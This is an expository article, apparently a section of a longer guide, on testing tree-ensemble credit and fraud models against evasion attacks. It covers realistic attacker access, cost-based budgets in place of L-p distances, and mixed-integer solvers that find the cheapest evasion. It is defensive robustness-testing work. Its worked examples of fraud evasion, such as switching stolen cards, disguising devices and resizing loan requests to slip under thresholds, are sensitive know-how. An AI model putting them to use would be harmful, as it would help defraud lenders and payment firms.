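Changing the object can also alter features the attacker didn't mean to touch. If x is the original feature vector, δ the intended change and η the side effect, the model's input is x + δ + η. In an Android app, adding a call to a system function also requires valid parameters and supporting code, which may show up as further features. A fraudster who switches cards to get a clean payment history may also change the issuer and country. Side effects can help or hurt the attacker. In a tree ensemble, they can change the output only by moving a feature across a split threshold, which can undo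 the evasion.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack exists only if some evasion in feature space obeys the feature rules. They also prove that such an evasion is enough if the attacker can turn the original object into one that produces any row the rules allow. An attacker can do this for image pixels, and an applicant can more or less do it for the requested loan amount, but nobody can do it for a whole set of payment profiles. If the attacker can do this for only some features, they can restrict the search to those.

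If an exhaustive search of feature space finds no evasion, a tester can rule out real attacks without building anything, provided the feature rules don't exclude any real object. An evasion that the search does find is only a candidate until someone builds a real object with those features.

Attackers can sometimes automate building an evasive input. Pierazzi and colleagues copied working code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones and evaded DREBIN, a malware detector, usually in minutes per app. DREBIN is a linear model, so their success rates don't carry over to trees, but the two results hold for any type of classifier.

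### How much feedback an attacker gets

Published attacks often assume more access than companies give. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Of these, 34.6% said that outsiders could query their model, but only 4.1% said that outsiders could also access the model itself, as a white-box attack requires. Grosse and colleagues also asked how many queries outsiders could make and compared the answers with the number that 11 published black-box evasion attacks needed.

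| Number of queries | Share of respondents who allow it | Published attacks that need it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Few companies that limit queries allow as many as most of the attacks need. The attacks would still work where queries are unlimited, so Grosse and colleagues say research is too generous to attackers but don't dismiss the threat. The survey is weak evidence about banks, because only 4.8% of respondents worked in finance and insurance. Respondents also may not have counted ordinary payments as queries, although a fraudster can learn from those payments.

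In credit and fraud, queries are also risky for the attacker. Melo and colleagues ran 500 iterations of random search in each case, but acknowledge that a real attacker can make only a limited number of attempts before the system flags them. A fraudster who tests a stolen card may get it blocked. In many countries, a loan application adds an inquiry to the applicant's credit file, so repeated attempts can make the next application look worse.

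Attackers are also more likely to see decisions than scores. Someone paying in an online shop, for example, normally learns only whether the payment went through. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023), however, assumes that the attacker can submit any record and see its score, and the more sophisticated searches by Melo and colleagues also use scores.

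Even that answer may reveal little about the model. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) describe Facebook's spam detector, whose four layers mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that need many queries. The final output combines several layers and arrives after a delay. Apruzzese and colleagues call some systems "invisible" because attackers get no usable feedback and may not know that a model is involved.

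Human review makes the attacker's feedback noisier. At BGL BNP Paribas, the overdraft model approves safe requests automatically, and an employee reviews the rest and can overrule a rejection. A customer whose overdraft goes through can't tell whether the model or the employee approved it. Like fraud investigators, the employee doesn't see the requests the model approves, so the bank discovers an evasion only if the customer fails to repay.

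Other companies send borderline cases to people. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning phishing detector was uncertain about some 9,000 samples in July 2022, all of which needed manual review. If an attacker's sample only just crosses such a system's threshold, an analyst will still review it, so the attacker has to clear the threshold by a margin. Tests that stop as soon as the decision changes will therefore overstate the attacker's success.

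### What real attackers do

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers mostly use simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved gradients or adversarial examples. They also examined the 9,000 phishing samples by hand. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and a small subset of the rest used tricks known for decades.

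A 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector gave similar results. Apruzzese and colleagues report that the winning and third-placed teams both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to submit, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Counting queries alone would therefore miss much of the time the attack took.

The researchers acknowledge a gap in this evidence, since an incident database would not include a gradient attack that nobody recognised. The evidence is also less relevant to tree ensembles than the paper's title suggests, because gradients don't work on trees and an attacker would have to use trial and error or some other search anyway. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) similarly notes that an attacker could follow much the same procedure as a gradient attack on a malware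 detector by trying random changes and keeping the best one.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders can't normally query a network intrusion detector, and that the practical attacks are simple changes made without knowledge of the model. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) is similarly sceptical. Both cite Apruzzese and colleagues on what real attackers do, so they add little independent evidence on that question.

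None of the case studies by Apruzzese and colleagues covers a tree-based credit or fraud model. The closest evidence comes from Melo and colleagues, who list changing amounts and times, switching cards and faking locations as common fraud tactics. None of these tactics requires knowledge of the model.

### When to assume the worst

One reply is that defenders should assume a worst-case attacker anyway. Pierazzi and colleagues give their attacker full knowledge of the detector, following Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret. Former employees can leak a design, and an attacker might also train a similar model and practise attacks on it.

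This reasoning holds if the assumed attacker can do everything the real one can. If the assumed attacker can't change the decision, neither can the real one. Kireev and colleagues apply the same logic to costs. A defender needs only a lower bound on what each change costs the attacker.

But many "worst-case" tests don't meet this condition. Suppose a test gives the attacker every threshold in a fraud model but allows only small changes to each column. A fraudster who knows nothing about the model but has a second stolen card can make a much larger change, so a model that passes the test may still fail to catch them.

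The reasoning also holds only when a model passes the test. If one credit model relies on bureau records and another on stated income that nobody checks, a test that lets the attacker change every feature might rank the second model higher, although real applicants would find it much easier to fool. Apruzzese and colleagues also see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common.

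For credit and fraud models, it seems best to assume the attacker knows the model but to allow only the changes they could actually make. One leak could reveal the model to every fraudster, whereas altering bureau records would take a separate break-in.

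## Why do L-p distances fit tabular data poorly, and what replaces them?

Even with the right mask and rules, an attacker can usually choose between many valid records, and a test needs some way to compare them. Most research on evasion uses an L-p distance. If Δ₁ to Δₙ are the changes to a record's n columns, the three common versions are:

- L1 = |Δ₁| + … + |Δₙ|, the total change
- L2 = √(Δ₁² + … + Δₙ²), the straight-line distance
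- L∞ (L-infinity) = the largest of |Δ₁|, …, |Δₙ|

L-p distances suit images fairly well because every feature is a pixel's brightness, measured on the same scale. A loan application mixes dollars, months and categories, which have no common scale.

### The same loans in different units

In the earlier loan example, the lender rejected a request for $15,000 over 36 months, with an instalment of $498. The applicant could validly evade the model by asking for either $12,043 over 36 months or $14,000 over 60 months. The table shows how far each of these is from the original request. The scaled distances use each change divided by the column's range in the training data. These ranges, which are invented, are $40,000 for the amount, 24 months for the term and $1,300 for the instalment.

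| | $12,043 over 36 months | $14,000 over 60 months |
|---|---|---|
| Change in amount | $2,957 | $1,000 |
| Change in term | 0 months | 24 months |
| Change in instalment | $98 | $187 |
| L1, raw units | 3,055 | 1,211 |
| L2, raw units | 2,959 | 1,018 |
| L∞, raw units | 2,957 | 1,000 |
| L1, scaled | 0.15 | 1.17 |
| L2, scaled | 0.11 | 1.01 |
| L∞, scaled | 0.08 | 1.00 |

In raw units, the 60-month loan is much closer to the original than the other loan is, because the amount outweighs everything else. After scaling, the 60-month loan is about 8 to 13 times further away than the other, because the term has only two values and switching between them covers its whole range. If the lender introduced an 84-month loan, the scaled distance for the same 24-month extension would fall from 1 to 0.5, even though nothing had changed for this applicant.

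### Changing the units but not the model

This problem is especially clear in tree models, because a split only checks whether a value is above a threshold. If an engineer replaces every income with its logarithm and does the same to the income thresholds, the L-p distances between applicants change, but each applicant still ends up in the same leaves. Any strictly increasing function g preserves the leaf assignments in this way, because x > t exactly when g(x) > g(t).

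Suppose incomes in the data range from $5,000 to $500,000, and two applicants each need $10,000 more income to cross a threshold.

| Income | Threshold | Distance with dollars scaled to 0–1 | Distance with logarithms scaled to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $50,000 | 0.020 | 0.048 |
| $390,000 | $400,000 | 0.020 | 0.005 |

With an L∞ budget of 0.03, the first applicant can evade the dollar version of the model but not the logarithmic one. With a budget of 0.01, the second applicant can evade only the logarithmic version. Changing only the units could therefore raise or lower the model's reported robustness.

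Retraining the trees on the new units would make little difference, because the learning algorithm chooses splits by the order of the values. At most, a threshold might move slightly between two neighbouring records. A neural network would usually learn a somewhat different function from rescaled inputs, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the units from a change in the model.

The tester can avoid this problem by measuring what the real-world change would cost to make. Forging a payslip to add $10,000 to an income costs the same whether the lender stores income in dollars or as a logarithm.

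### Categories and directions

In one-hot form, swapping one category for another changes one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The distance is always 2 in L1, √2 in L2 and 1 in L∞. Changing a loan's purpose from "car" to "wedding" is therefore the same distance as changing it from "car" to "medical", even if the lender asks for a hospital bill only for the medical loan.

According to *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025), numerical changes can often fool a model with a much smaller L2 budget than a category swap needs, so a tester must either restrict swaps severely or allow very large numerical changes.

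An L∞ budget below 1 forbids every swap. But if the numerical features run from 0 to 1, a budget of 1 lets each of them take any value in its range, so the budget no longer restricts anything.

An attack that ignores the one-hot rule can get around the lower budget. Suppose a tree splits the Visa and Mastercard columns at 0.5. Changing Visa from 1 to 0.49 and Mastercard from 0 to 0.51 has the same effect on the tree as a full swap, but the L∞ distance is only 0.51. The altered record is invalid, so this evasion would count only towards the gross success rate.

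A partial fix is to measure numbers and categories separately. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, combine a scaled straight-line distance for numerical features with a count of changed columns for categorical ones, so a swap counts as 2. Successful attacks keep their full weight in the results up to this threshold:

threshold = 2C + the sum of |median of feature j| over all numerical features

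Here C is the number of categorical features. Beyond the threshold, the weight falls, reaching 10% at twice the threshold. The threshold is loose, since a record could change every categorical feature at once and still receive full weight. Swapping one category for any other also still counts as the same distance.

L-p distances are also symmetric, so raising a feature by 10 counts the same as lowering it by 10. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of malware, where removing a digital signature is easier than adding one from Microsoft.

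### What counts as a small change?

Researchers originally limited L-p distances so that an altered image would look the same to a person. It is unclear what looking the same means for a payment. Kireev and colleagues ask whether anyone would notice a change from $200 to $201, or from an Android phone to an iPhone. They also question whether a change needs to go unnoticed. A fraudster who gets a $2,000 payment past the model has succeeded, even if the original attempt was for $200.

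Small changes can also be implausible. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) notes in a review of the literature that even a minimal change may break a logical or business rule that an expert would expect a record to follow. For example, changing the number of credit inquiries from 3 to 2.5 is a small change, but the number of inquiries must be an integer.

### A separate limit for each feature

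The simplest replacement gives each feature its own limits. Chen and colleagues let the attacker move feature j anywhere in the interval

[x_j − l_j, x_j + h_j]

where l_j is the largest allowed decrease and h_j the largest allowed increase. If all these limits were equal, this would be an ordinary L∞ budget.

They applied the idea to a boosted-tree detector of spam links on Twitter. Its 25 features describe the account, its posts and the chain of redirects behind each link. They judged the cost to a spammer of increasing or decreasing each feature as negligible, low, medium or high.

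| Feature | Cost to decrease | Cost to increase | Reason for the higher cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of countries the redirects pass through | medium | negligible | The spammer loses flexibility. |
| Number of tweets from the account | negligible | medium | Unusually high activity attracts attention. |
| Average number of server addresses per final page | low | high | The spammer needs more servers from hosts that tolerate crime. |

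Features that cost the attacker less to change get wider limits. In one setting, the limits are 8%, 4%, 2% and 0% of a feature's maximum for negligible, low, medium and high costs. Limits can also depend on the record. For example, if the model is very confident that a record is malicious, the tester might let the attacker increase a feature but not decrease it, and otherwise allow a change of up to 10% in either direction.

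Kireev and colleagues object that independent limits ignore the total cost. An attacker who can afford any one of ten changes may not be able to afford all ten, but the limits allow it. When Chen and colleagues measure how expensive a model is to evade, they therefore add up the changes:

cost = Σ_j (u_j × increase in feature j + v_j × decrease in feature j)

This is an L1 distance with a separate weight for each feature and direction. Raising feature j by one unit adds u_j to the distance, and lowering it by one unit adds v_j. In the setting above, the weights are 1, 2, 4 and infinity. A feature whose limit is 0% in one direction has infinite weight in that direction, so it cannot change that way.

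### Rules with prices

Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019), in *TREANT*, a method for training evasion-resistant trees, describe an attacker by a list of rewriting rules R and a budget K. Each rule has this form:

if a ≤ x_f ≤ b, the attacker may add any amount from δ₁ to δ₂ to feature f, at a price of k

The attacker can apply the rules in any order until the budget runs out. Increasing a feature and decreasing it can have separate rules that use different amounts of the budget. Rules can also change categorical features. In a census dataset, one rule uses 1 unit of the budget to let a divorced or separated person claim never to have married, while another uses 100 units to let someone raise their weekly working hours by up to four.

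For a credit-card dataset from Taiwan, one rule lets the attacker reduce September's bill by 4,000 Taiwan dollars if the bill is between 20,000 and 500,000. Each use takes 10 units of the attacker's budget. An attacker with 60 units can reduce a bill of 30,000 to 26,000, then 22,000, then 18,000. The rule then no longer applies, and the attacker has 30 units left for other changes.

Kireev and colleagues group this method with those that limit each feature independently, but that seems wrong because all the rules share one budget. Chen and colleagues claim that their limits can represent as much as the rules can, which also seems doubtful, because a set of intervals can't represent an attacker who can make either of two changes but not both.

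Each rule changes only one feature, so a rule that cuts the loan amount would leave the old instalment in place. The tester would need a separate step to recompute it. *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (2020) uses the same kind of rule, but its method can handle an attacker written as any ordinary program. Such a program could change the amount and then apply the instalment formula.

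### Weights for what a reviewer would check

Other researchers keep the idea of an unnoticeable change but redefine it. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, argue that a loan officer checks an applicant's income more closely than their number of pets, so an attacker should prefer to change the pets. They multiply each change by a weight before calculating the distance:

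perceptibility = ‖v ⊙ (x′ − x)‖_p²

Here v is the list of weights and ‖·‖_p is the L-p distance. Each weight is proportional to the absolute value of the feature's correlation with the outcome, such as default.

On four credit datasets, their attack's changes were on average 1.7 times as large in ordinary L2 distance as those of DeepFool, an attack designed for images. Under the weighted distance, its changes were smaller than DeepFool's on every dataset. The researchers tested only neural networks and dropped categories with no natural order, so the experiments don't cover category swaps or trees.

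Correlation is also only a guess at which features a reviewer would check, as Ballet and colleagues acknowledge. A credit bureau field that hardly correlates with default would get a weight near zero, so changing it would add almost nothing to the distance, even though the applicant can't edit it. A separate mask would have to rule out that change.

### Costs and profits

Kireev and colleagues replace the distance with a cost function, which gives the money or effort needed to turn one record into another. Their cost-bounded attacker looks for a valid record x′ such that

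c(x′) ≠ c(x) and cost(x, x′) ≤ B

where c is the model's decision and B is the budget. The only requirement on the cost is that it is zero when nothing changes and positive otherwise. It can differ between directions and between pairs of categories. In practice, Kireev and colleagues price each feature separately and add up the prices.

A fixed budget treats all successful evasions as equally valuable. Their utility-bounded attacker instead requires a minimum profit, τ:

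c(x′) ≠ c(x) and gain(x′) − cost(x, x′) ≥ τ

If every altered version of a record yields the same gain, the second condition becomes cost(x, x′) ≤ gain(x) − τ, so the cost budget for each record rises with its gain.

For online payments, they assume that disguising the device costs $0.10, a new email address costs $0.20 and a different type of stolen card costs $20. The gain is the payment amount. The first two evasions in the table below use these prices, and the third uses an invented cost of $50.

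| Payment | Cost of evasion | Within a $30 budget? | Gain minus cost | Worthwhile if τ = 0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $20 | yes | −$5 | no |
| $200 | $20.30 | yes | $179.70 | yes |
| $2,000 | $50 | no | $1,950 | yes |

The $30 budget counts an evasion that would lose the fraudster money and excludes the most profitable one.

Adding up a cost for each changed feature can overcount when one action changes several columns. If buying a stolen card changes the card's type, issuer and country, a tester should count the cost of the card once. Similarly, if an applicant cuts the loan amount, the lower instalment that follows should add no further cost. It is safer to assign costs to the attacker's actions and then work out which columns each action changes.

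### What do the two loans cost?

Suppose the applicant in the loan example needs the full $15,000 and intends to repay it. The interest on $12,043 over 36 months comes to about $2,357, while the interest on $14,000 over 60 months is about $4,685. The smaller loan also leaves the applicant $2,957 short, compared with $1,000 for the longer one. If they borrow the shortfall elsewhere and pay r dollars of interest for each dollar borrowed, their total interest is:

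- 2,357 + 2,957r for the 36-month loan
- 4,685 + 1,000r for the 60-month loan

The 36-month loan is cheaper unless r, the interest paid per dollar borrowed, is above about 1.19. If r is 0.20, close to what this lender charges over three years, the 36-month loan costs a total of about $2,948 and the longer loan about $4,885. The original loan would have cost $2,936 in interest, so evading the model by asking for less would cost the applicant only about $13 more. This calculation ignores when the payments fall due. Someone who can't spare $400 a month might still choose the longer loan for its $311 instalment.

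The order reverses for someone who never intends to repay. Interest doesn't matter to them, so they lose $2,957 by taking the smaller loan and only $1,000 by taking the longer one. Kireev and colleagues assume something like this attacker for home loans, because they count the full credit amount as the gain and don't subtract repayments.

Raw L-p distances favoured the 60-month loan and scaled ones favoured the 36-month loan, but neither result reflected the applicant's intentions.

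### The case for L-p distances

L-p distances do have practical advantages. They require no knowledge of stolen-card prices, and other researchers can recompute them from the data. The success rates of two attacks are also directly comparable if both attacks use the same model, columns and budget.

Comparisons across datasets are less reliable because the same L2 budget, spread equally, allows less change per column when a dataset has more columns. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, a study of neural networks, Simonetto and colleagues use an L2 budget of 0.5 for every dataset. If all columns run from 0 to 1 and an attack changes them equally, each of the 63 web-address features can change by up to 0.063, but each of the 756 botnet features by only 0.018. How a dataset is prepared also matters, since the same budget would allow half as much change per column in the 188-column version of LCLD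 as in the 47-column version.

Simonetto and colleagues chose L2 partly because people review cases in some critical systems and could catch an altered record. They point out that nobody had compared the proposed measures of imperceptibility with human judgements or with each other, which is a fair criticism of the correlation weights. But their view that L2 suits both numerical and categorical features is hard to accept for one-hot columns, where changing the category produces a distance of 1.41, almost three times their budget.

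A reviewer normally sees only the record that the attacker submits and has no original to compare it with, so the attacker needs that record to look ordinary. A large change may even make a suspicious payment look less suspicious. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) claims that people notice altered values more readily in tables than in images, which would support keeping changes small. Distance from the original matters more if the reviewer can see the original, for example when a rejected applicant applies again the next day with a different income.

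Kireev and colleagues suggest that the cost approach can include the risk of getting caught by subtracting the expected loss from the gain. If an investigator has a 10% chance of stopping a $2,000 payment, the expected gain falls by $200.

### Who sets the prices?

Attackers have good reason to know their own costs, but defenders have to estimate them. Kireev and colleagues took some prices from darknet markets and assumed others. For home loans, they priced a new phone number at $10 and a temporary change to official documents, such as transferring ownership of a car, at $100. They assumed raising an income by $1 costs $1. That may be reasonable if the lender checks bank statements, but claiming a higher income costs nothing if the lender accepts whatever the applicant types.

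Calzavara and colleagues chose which features to attack after examining each one's importance and the distribution of its values, which doesn't show that an attacker can change those features. They also don't derive the costs of the changes from any market. One of their credit-card rules raises the customer's credit limit, which the bank sets. Another reduces a repayment delay, which a customer could do by paying earlier, but that would also make the customer a lower credit risk.

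Chen and colleagues base their cost categories on how spammers operate, but they tune the width of the limits. They tried 19 combinations and looked for the best balance between accuracy and robustness. A combination chosen this way may produce a good detector, but it doesn't estimate what spammers can afford.

Defenders don't need exact prices if they only want to show that a model is safe against a given budget. As Kireev and colleagues argue, it is enough to have a lower bound on the attacker's costs. If every assumed price is at or below the real one, any change that the attacker can afford in reality is also affordable in the test:

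if assumed cost(x, x′) ≤ real cost(x, x′) ≤ B, then the test includes x′

So if no record in the test evades the model, no record the real attacker can afford will evade it either. For the utility-bounded version, the assumed gain must also be at least as high as the real gain.

For example, suppose testers price stolen cards at $20 and find no evasion within a $10 budget. That conclusion still holds if cards cost $25, but if they cost $5, a fraudster with $10 can switch cards, which the test did not include. Reuse can also lower costs. A fraudster who pays once for software that disguises a device can use it for thousands of payments, so the cost per payment may be close to zero.

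The argument also requires proof that no affordable evasion exists, not just a search that fails to find one.

Assuming very low costs for changing features avoids underestimating the attacker, but it can make a test useless. If every change is free, the attacker can make any change that the mask and rules allow, and almost any model that relies on mutable features will fail. Training a model to resist such an attacker may also reduce its accuracy. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (2023), which covers both neural networks and trees, warns that in some applications even a small loss of accuracy could cost more than the attacks. It leaves open what happens when the assumed costs are wrong, and Kireev and colleagues also leave this for future work.

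A lower bound is not enough to decide which of two models is harder to evade. Chen and colleagues calculated the average size of the smallest or cheapest evasion for several boosted-tree spam detectors. The table compares a detector that an earlier method trained against an L∞ budget of 0.03 with one trained using the limits of 8%, 4%, 2% and 0%. The weights are for negligible, low, medium and high costs, in that order.

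| Measure | Trained with the L∞ budget | Trained with per-feature limits |
|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 0.036 | 0.027 |
| Cost with weights 1, 2, 4 and infinity | 0.080 | 0.099 |
| Cost with weights 1, 2, 3 and 3 | 0.070 | 0.051 |

The second model is harder to evade than the first only under the first set of weights. The sets differ mainly in whether a spammer can make high-cost changes at all. No weight in the second set is higher than its counterpart in the first, so a defender who is unsure should use the second set to check whether a model is safe. To choose between the models, the defender would need to find out whether spammers can get those extra servers.

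## How do exact solvers find the cheapest allowed evasion?

To show that a model is safe from attackers with a given budget, a tester needs a search guaranteed to find an evasion within that budget if one exists. Exact solvers provide this guarantee. They either find a valid evasion and prove that none is cheaper, or prove that no valid evasion exists. They need white-box access to the model, which the defender has.

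### Turning trees into equations

Kantchelian and colleagues write evasion as a mixed-integer linear program and solve it with Gurobi, a commercial solver. A linear program minimises a weighted sum of variables, subject to limits on other weighted sums, such as 2x + 3y ≤ 10. In a mixed-integer program, some of the variables must be whole numbers, here 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

In a small example, the two-tree lender's first tree tests the amount against $10,000 and then card use against 40%. Its second tree tests the amount against $8,000. The lender approves the applicant if the leaf outputs, shown in the last row of the table, add up to zero or less.

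| Part of the program | In the example |
|---|---|
| One 0/1 variable per threshold test | p₈ (amount below $8,000), p₁₀ (amount below $10,000), p_c (card use below 40%) |
| Tests on the same feature agree | p₈ ≤ p₁₀ |
| One variable per leaf, and one leaf per tree | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1 and y₁ + y₂ = 1 |
| Leaves agree with the tests | x₁ = p₁₀, x₂ ≤ p_c ≤ 1 − x₃, y₁ = p₈ |
| The decision changes | −x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 2x₃ − y₁ + 1.5y₂ ≤ 0 |

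Without the second row, the solver could choose an amount that is both below $8,000 and at least $10,000. Trees that use the same threshold share one test variable. The leaf variables can be defined as any value from 0 to 1 because the other conditions force them to be 0 or 1. This leaves the solver fewer yes/no choices to make.

The distance is also a weighted sum of the tests. An applicant who wants $12,000 must cut the request by about $2,000 to get below $10,000, and by another $2,000 to get below $8,000. The program therefore minimises 2,000p₁₀ + 2,000p₈, plus a similar term for card use.

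### Adding the domain constraints

Research on explaining rejections has developed these programs further than research on attacks has. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change that would have led to a rejected applicant's approval, and finding it is mathematically the same problem as finding the cheapest evasion. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) lists several kinds of rule that a solver can enforce. The examples here are invented.

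| Rule | Example | Condition in the program |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable feature | The applicant has 5 credit inquiries. | inquiries = 5 |
| One direction only | Age can't fall. | age ≥ original age |
| One category | A loan has one purpose. | car + wedding + medical = 1 |
| If-then rule | A medical loan needs a hospital bill. | bill ≥ medical |
| Linear relation | Total debt is card debt plus other debt. | total = card + other |

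In the third and fourth rows, each name stands for a 0/1 variable. If "medical" is 1, "bill" must also be 1. If "medical" is 0, the condition allows "bill" to be either 0 or 1.

Immutable features make the program smaller, and bounds can too. If nobody can borrow more than $40,000, a test for amounts above $50,000 always fails.

The constraint that a one-hot block sums to 1 must include every category, even those no tree tests. If the model tests only "car" and "wedding", a program built from its thresholds has no variable for "medical", so requiring car + wedding = 1 would wrongly exclude medical loans.

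Linear relations need more than the threshold tests, which show only the interval a value lies in. An amount between $8,000 and $10,000 could be $8,500 or $9,500, and those loans have different instalments. Parmentier and Vidal therefore add variables that fill up in order, like a row of containers. With thresholds at $8,000 and $10,000 and a maximum of $15,000, the amount is

amount = 8,000μ₀ + 2,000μ₁ + 5,000μ₂, where 1 ≥ μ₀ ≥ μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ 0

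For a $9,000 loan, μ₀ is 1, μ₁ is 0.5 and μ₂ is 0. If a tree takes the "below $10,000" branch, the program sets μ₂ to 0. If a tree takes the "$8,000 or more" branch, it sets μ₀ to 1. This keeps the numeric value consistent with the branches, and other rules can use that value.

Changing the weights in the objective lets the solver minimize a cost function instead of a distance. Parmentier and Vidal allow separate weights for raising and lowering each feature, and a separate weight for each category. A cost that depends on two features at once needs extra variables, as in the loan example below.

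### The loan example as a program

In the earlier loan example, three trees test whether the amount exceeds $14,000, whether the instalment exceeds $400 and whether the applicant has more than 3 credit inquiries. Each tree outputs +1 or −1 depending on the result of its test. The applicant wants $15,000 over 36 months at 1% a month.

A linear program can handle the instalment formula once the rate R and the term T are fixed, because the power (1 + R)^T is then a constant and the instalment is proportional to the amount. With R at 1%, the instalment is 0.033214 × amount for a 36-month term and 0.022244 × amount for a 60-month term.

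To let the solver choose the term, the program gives each term its own amount, L₃₆ and L₆₀, and forces the unused one to be zero. The variables a, b and q are 1 if the conditions on the amount, instalment and inquiries hold, respectively. The variable s is 1 if the term is 36 months, and t is 1 if it is 60 months.

| Purpose | Condition |
|---|---|
| The lender accepts | (2a − 1) + (2b − 1) + (2q − 1) ≤ 0 |
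| Inquiries stay at 5 | q = 1 |
| The loan has one term | s + t = 1 |
| Only the chosen term has an amount | 0 ≤ L₃₆ ≤ 15,000s and 0 ≤ L₆₀ ≤ 15,000t |
| Amount | L = L₃₆ + L₆₀ |
| Instalment | I = 0.033214L₃₆ + 0.022244L₆₀ |
| The amount agrees with its test | 14,000.01a ≤ L ≤ 14,000 + 1,000a |
| The instalment agrees with its test | 400.01b ≤ I ≤ 400 + 100b |

Each tree has only one test, so its output is 2a − 1, 2b − 1 or 2q − 1, and the program needs no leaf variables. Because q is 1, the first condition holds only if a and b are both 0. The amount must therefore be at most $14,000 and the instalment at most $400.

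The objective depends on whether the attacker intends to repay. If so, the program minimises their total interest, including 20 cents for each dollar they borrow elsewhere.

| Attacker | Minimise | Cheapest evasion | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won't repay | 15,000 − L | $14,000 over 60 months | $1,000 |
| Will repay | 0.1957L₃₆ + 0.3347L₆₀ + 0.20(15,000 − L) | $12,043 over 36 months | $2,948 |

The second attacker's case shows how a solver can prove a minimum without trying every loan. Suppose the solver looks at 36-month loans first and finds the one that costs $2,948. Borrowing everything elsewhere would cost $3,000, and each dollar of a 60-month loan adds about 13 cents to that. Every 60-month loan therefore costs at least $3,000, which is more than $2,948, so the solver can discard them all.

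This method is called branch and bound. In a larger program, the solver temporarily lets undecided 0/1 variables take fractional values, which makes the problem much easier to solve. The minimum of this looser problem can't be higher than the branch's true minimum, so if it exceeds the cost of a known evasion, the solver can discard the branch.

A solver can also prove that no evasion exists. Suppose the lender offers only 36-month loans and the applicant needs at least $13,000. The instalment is then at least $431.79, so b must be 1. Because q is also 1, the total is at least +1 and the lender always rejects the application.

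### If the interest rate can vary

The instalment formula is not linear if both the amount and the rate can change, because it then multiplies one variable by a function of another. If two records satisfy a linear equation, the record halfway between them does too. The record halfway between two loans with different rates does not satisfy the instalment formula, even when both loans do.

| Loan over 36 months | Monthly rate | Instalment |
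|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1% | $332.14 |
| $14,000 | 1.5% | $506.13 |
| $12,000 (halfway) | 1.25% | $415.98 |

The halfway point between the first two instalments is $419.14, so a linear rule would be wrong by about $3 for the third loan.

If the lender uses a short list of rates, the program can treat each combination of rate and term as a separate option. Five rates and two terms give ten options, each with its own fixed number. If the rate can take any value, the tester needs either an approximation or a solver that handles non-linear equations, which usually takes longer.

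An approximation can still give a valid proof if it doesn't exclude any real loan. Suppose rates run from 1% to 1.5% a month. A 36-month instalment must then be between 0.033214 and 0.036152 times the amount, and both limits are linear in the amount. An applicant who needs $13,000 has an instalment of at least $431.79, so the earlier proof holds at every rate in that range. But if the solver finds an evasion under these looser rules, the tester has to check it against the exact formula.

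### Attacking first and repairing afterwards

Another approach is to run an ordinary attack and then use a solver to make the altered record valid. Simonetto and colleagues tried this on two neural networks, running a standard gradient attack and then using Gurobi to search for a valid record close to the altered one and within the perturbation budget.

| Share of starting records | LCLD (loans) | CTU-13 (botnets) |
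|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack changed the decision | 22.20% | 100% |
| Solver produced a valid record within the budget | 2.43% | 100% |
| Valid record changed the decision | 0% | 0% |

On the botnet data, the solver repaired every record, but every repair undid the evasion. On the loan data, it rarely produced a valid record. This is odd if the budget was measured from the original loan, which is itself valid and within any budget. The non-linear loan rules may have been too hard for the solver.

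Although these results come from neural networks, the same thing can happen with trees. Suppose an attack on the three-tree lender edits the fields separately and produces a $14,000 loan over 36 months with a $400 instalment. The nearest valid loan depends on the distance:

- In raw dollars, the nearest loan keeps the amount at about $14,000 and raises the instalment to $465.
- With the scaled L2 distance used earlier, the nearest loan is about $13,000 with an instalment of $432.

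The lender rejects both. The repair step looks for a valid loan near the altered one but ignores the $400 threshold. The full program includes the decision and the rules, so it finds loans that satisfy both.

### What the result proves

A solver run can end in four ways.

| Result | What the tester learns |
|---|---|
| An evasion with proof that it is the cheapest | the attacker's minimum cost |
| An evasion, but time ran out | an upper limit on the minimum cost, and often a lower one too |
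| Proof that no solution exists | no valid evasion exists under the stated rules and budget |
| No evasion, and time ran out | nothing about whether one exists |

An attack that makes larger changes than necessary can make a model look safer than it is. Parmentier and Vidal compared their solver with feature tweaking, which tries alternative paths through each tree but isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change. Feature tweaking produced changes 10.2 times as large as necessary on a credit-card default dataset and 31.7 times as large on a dataset of news articles.

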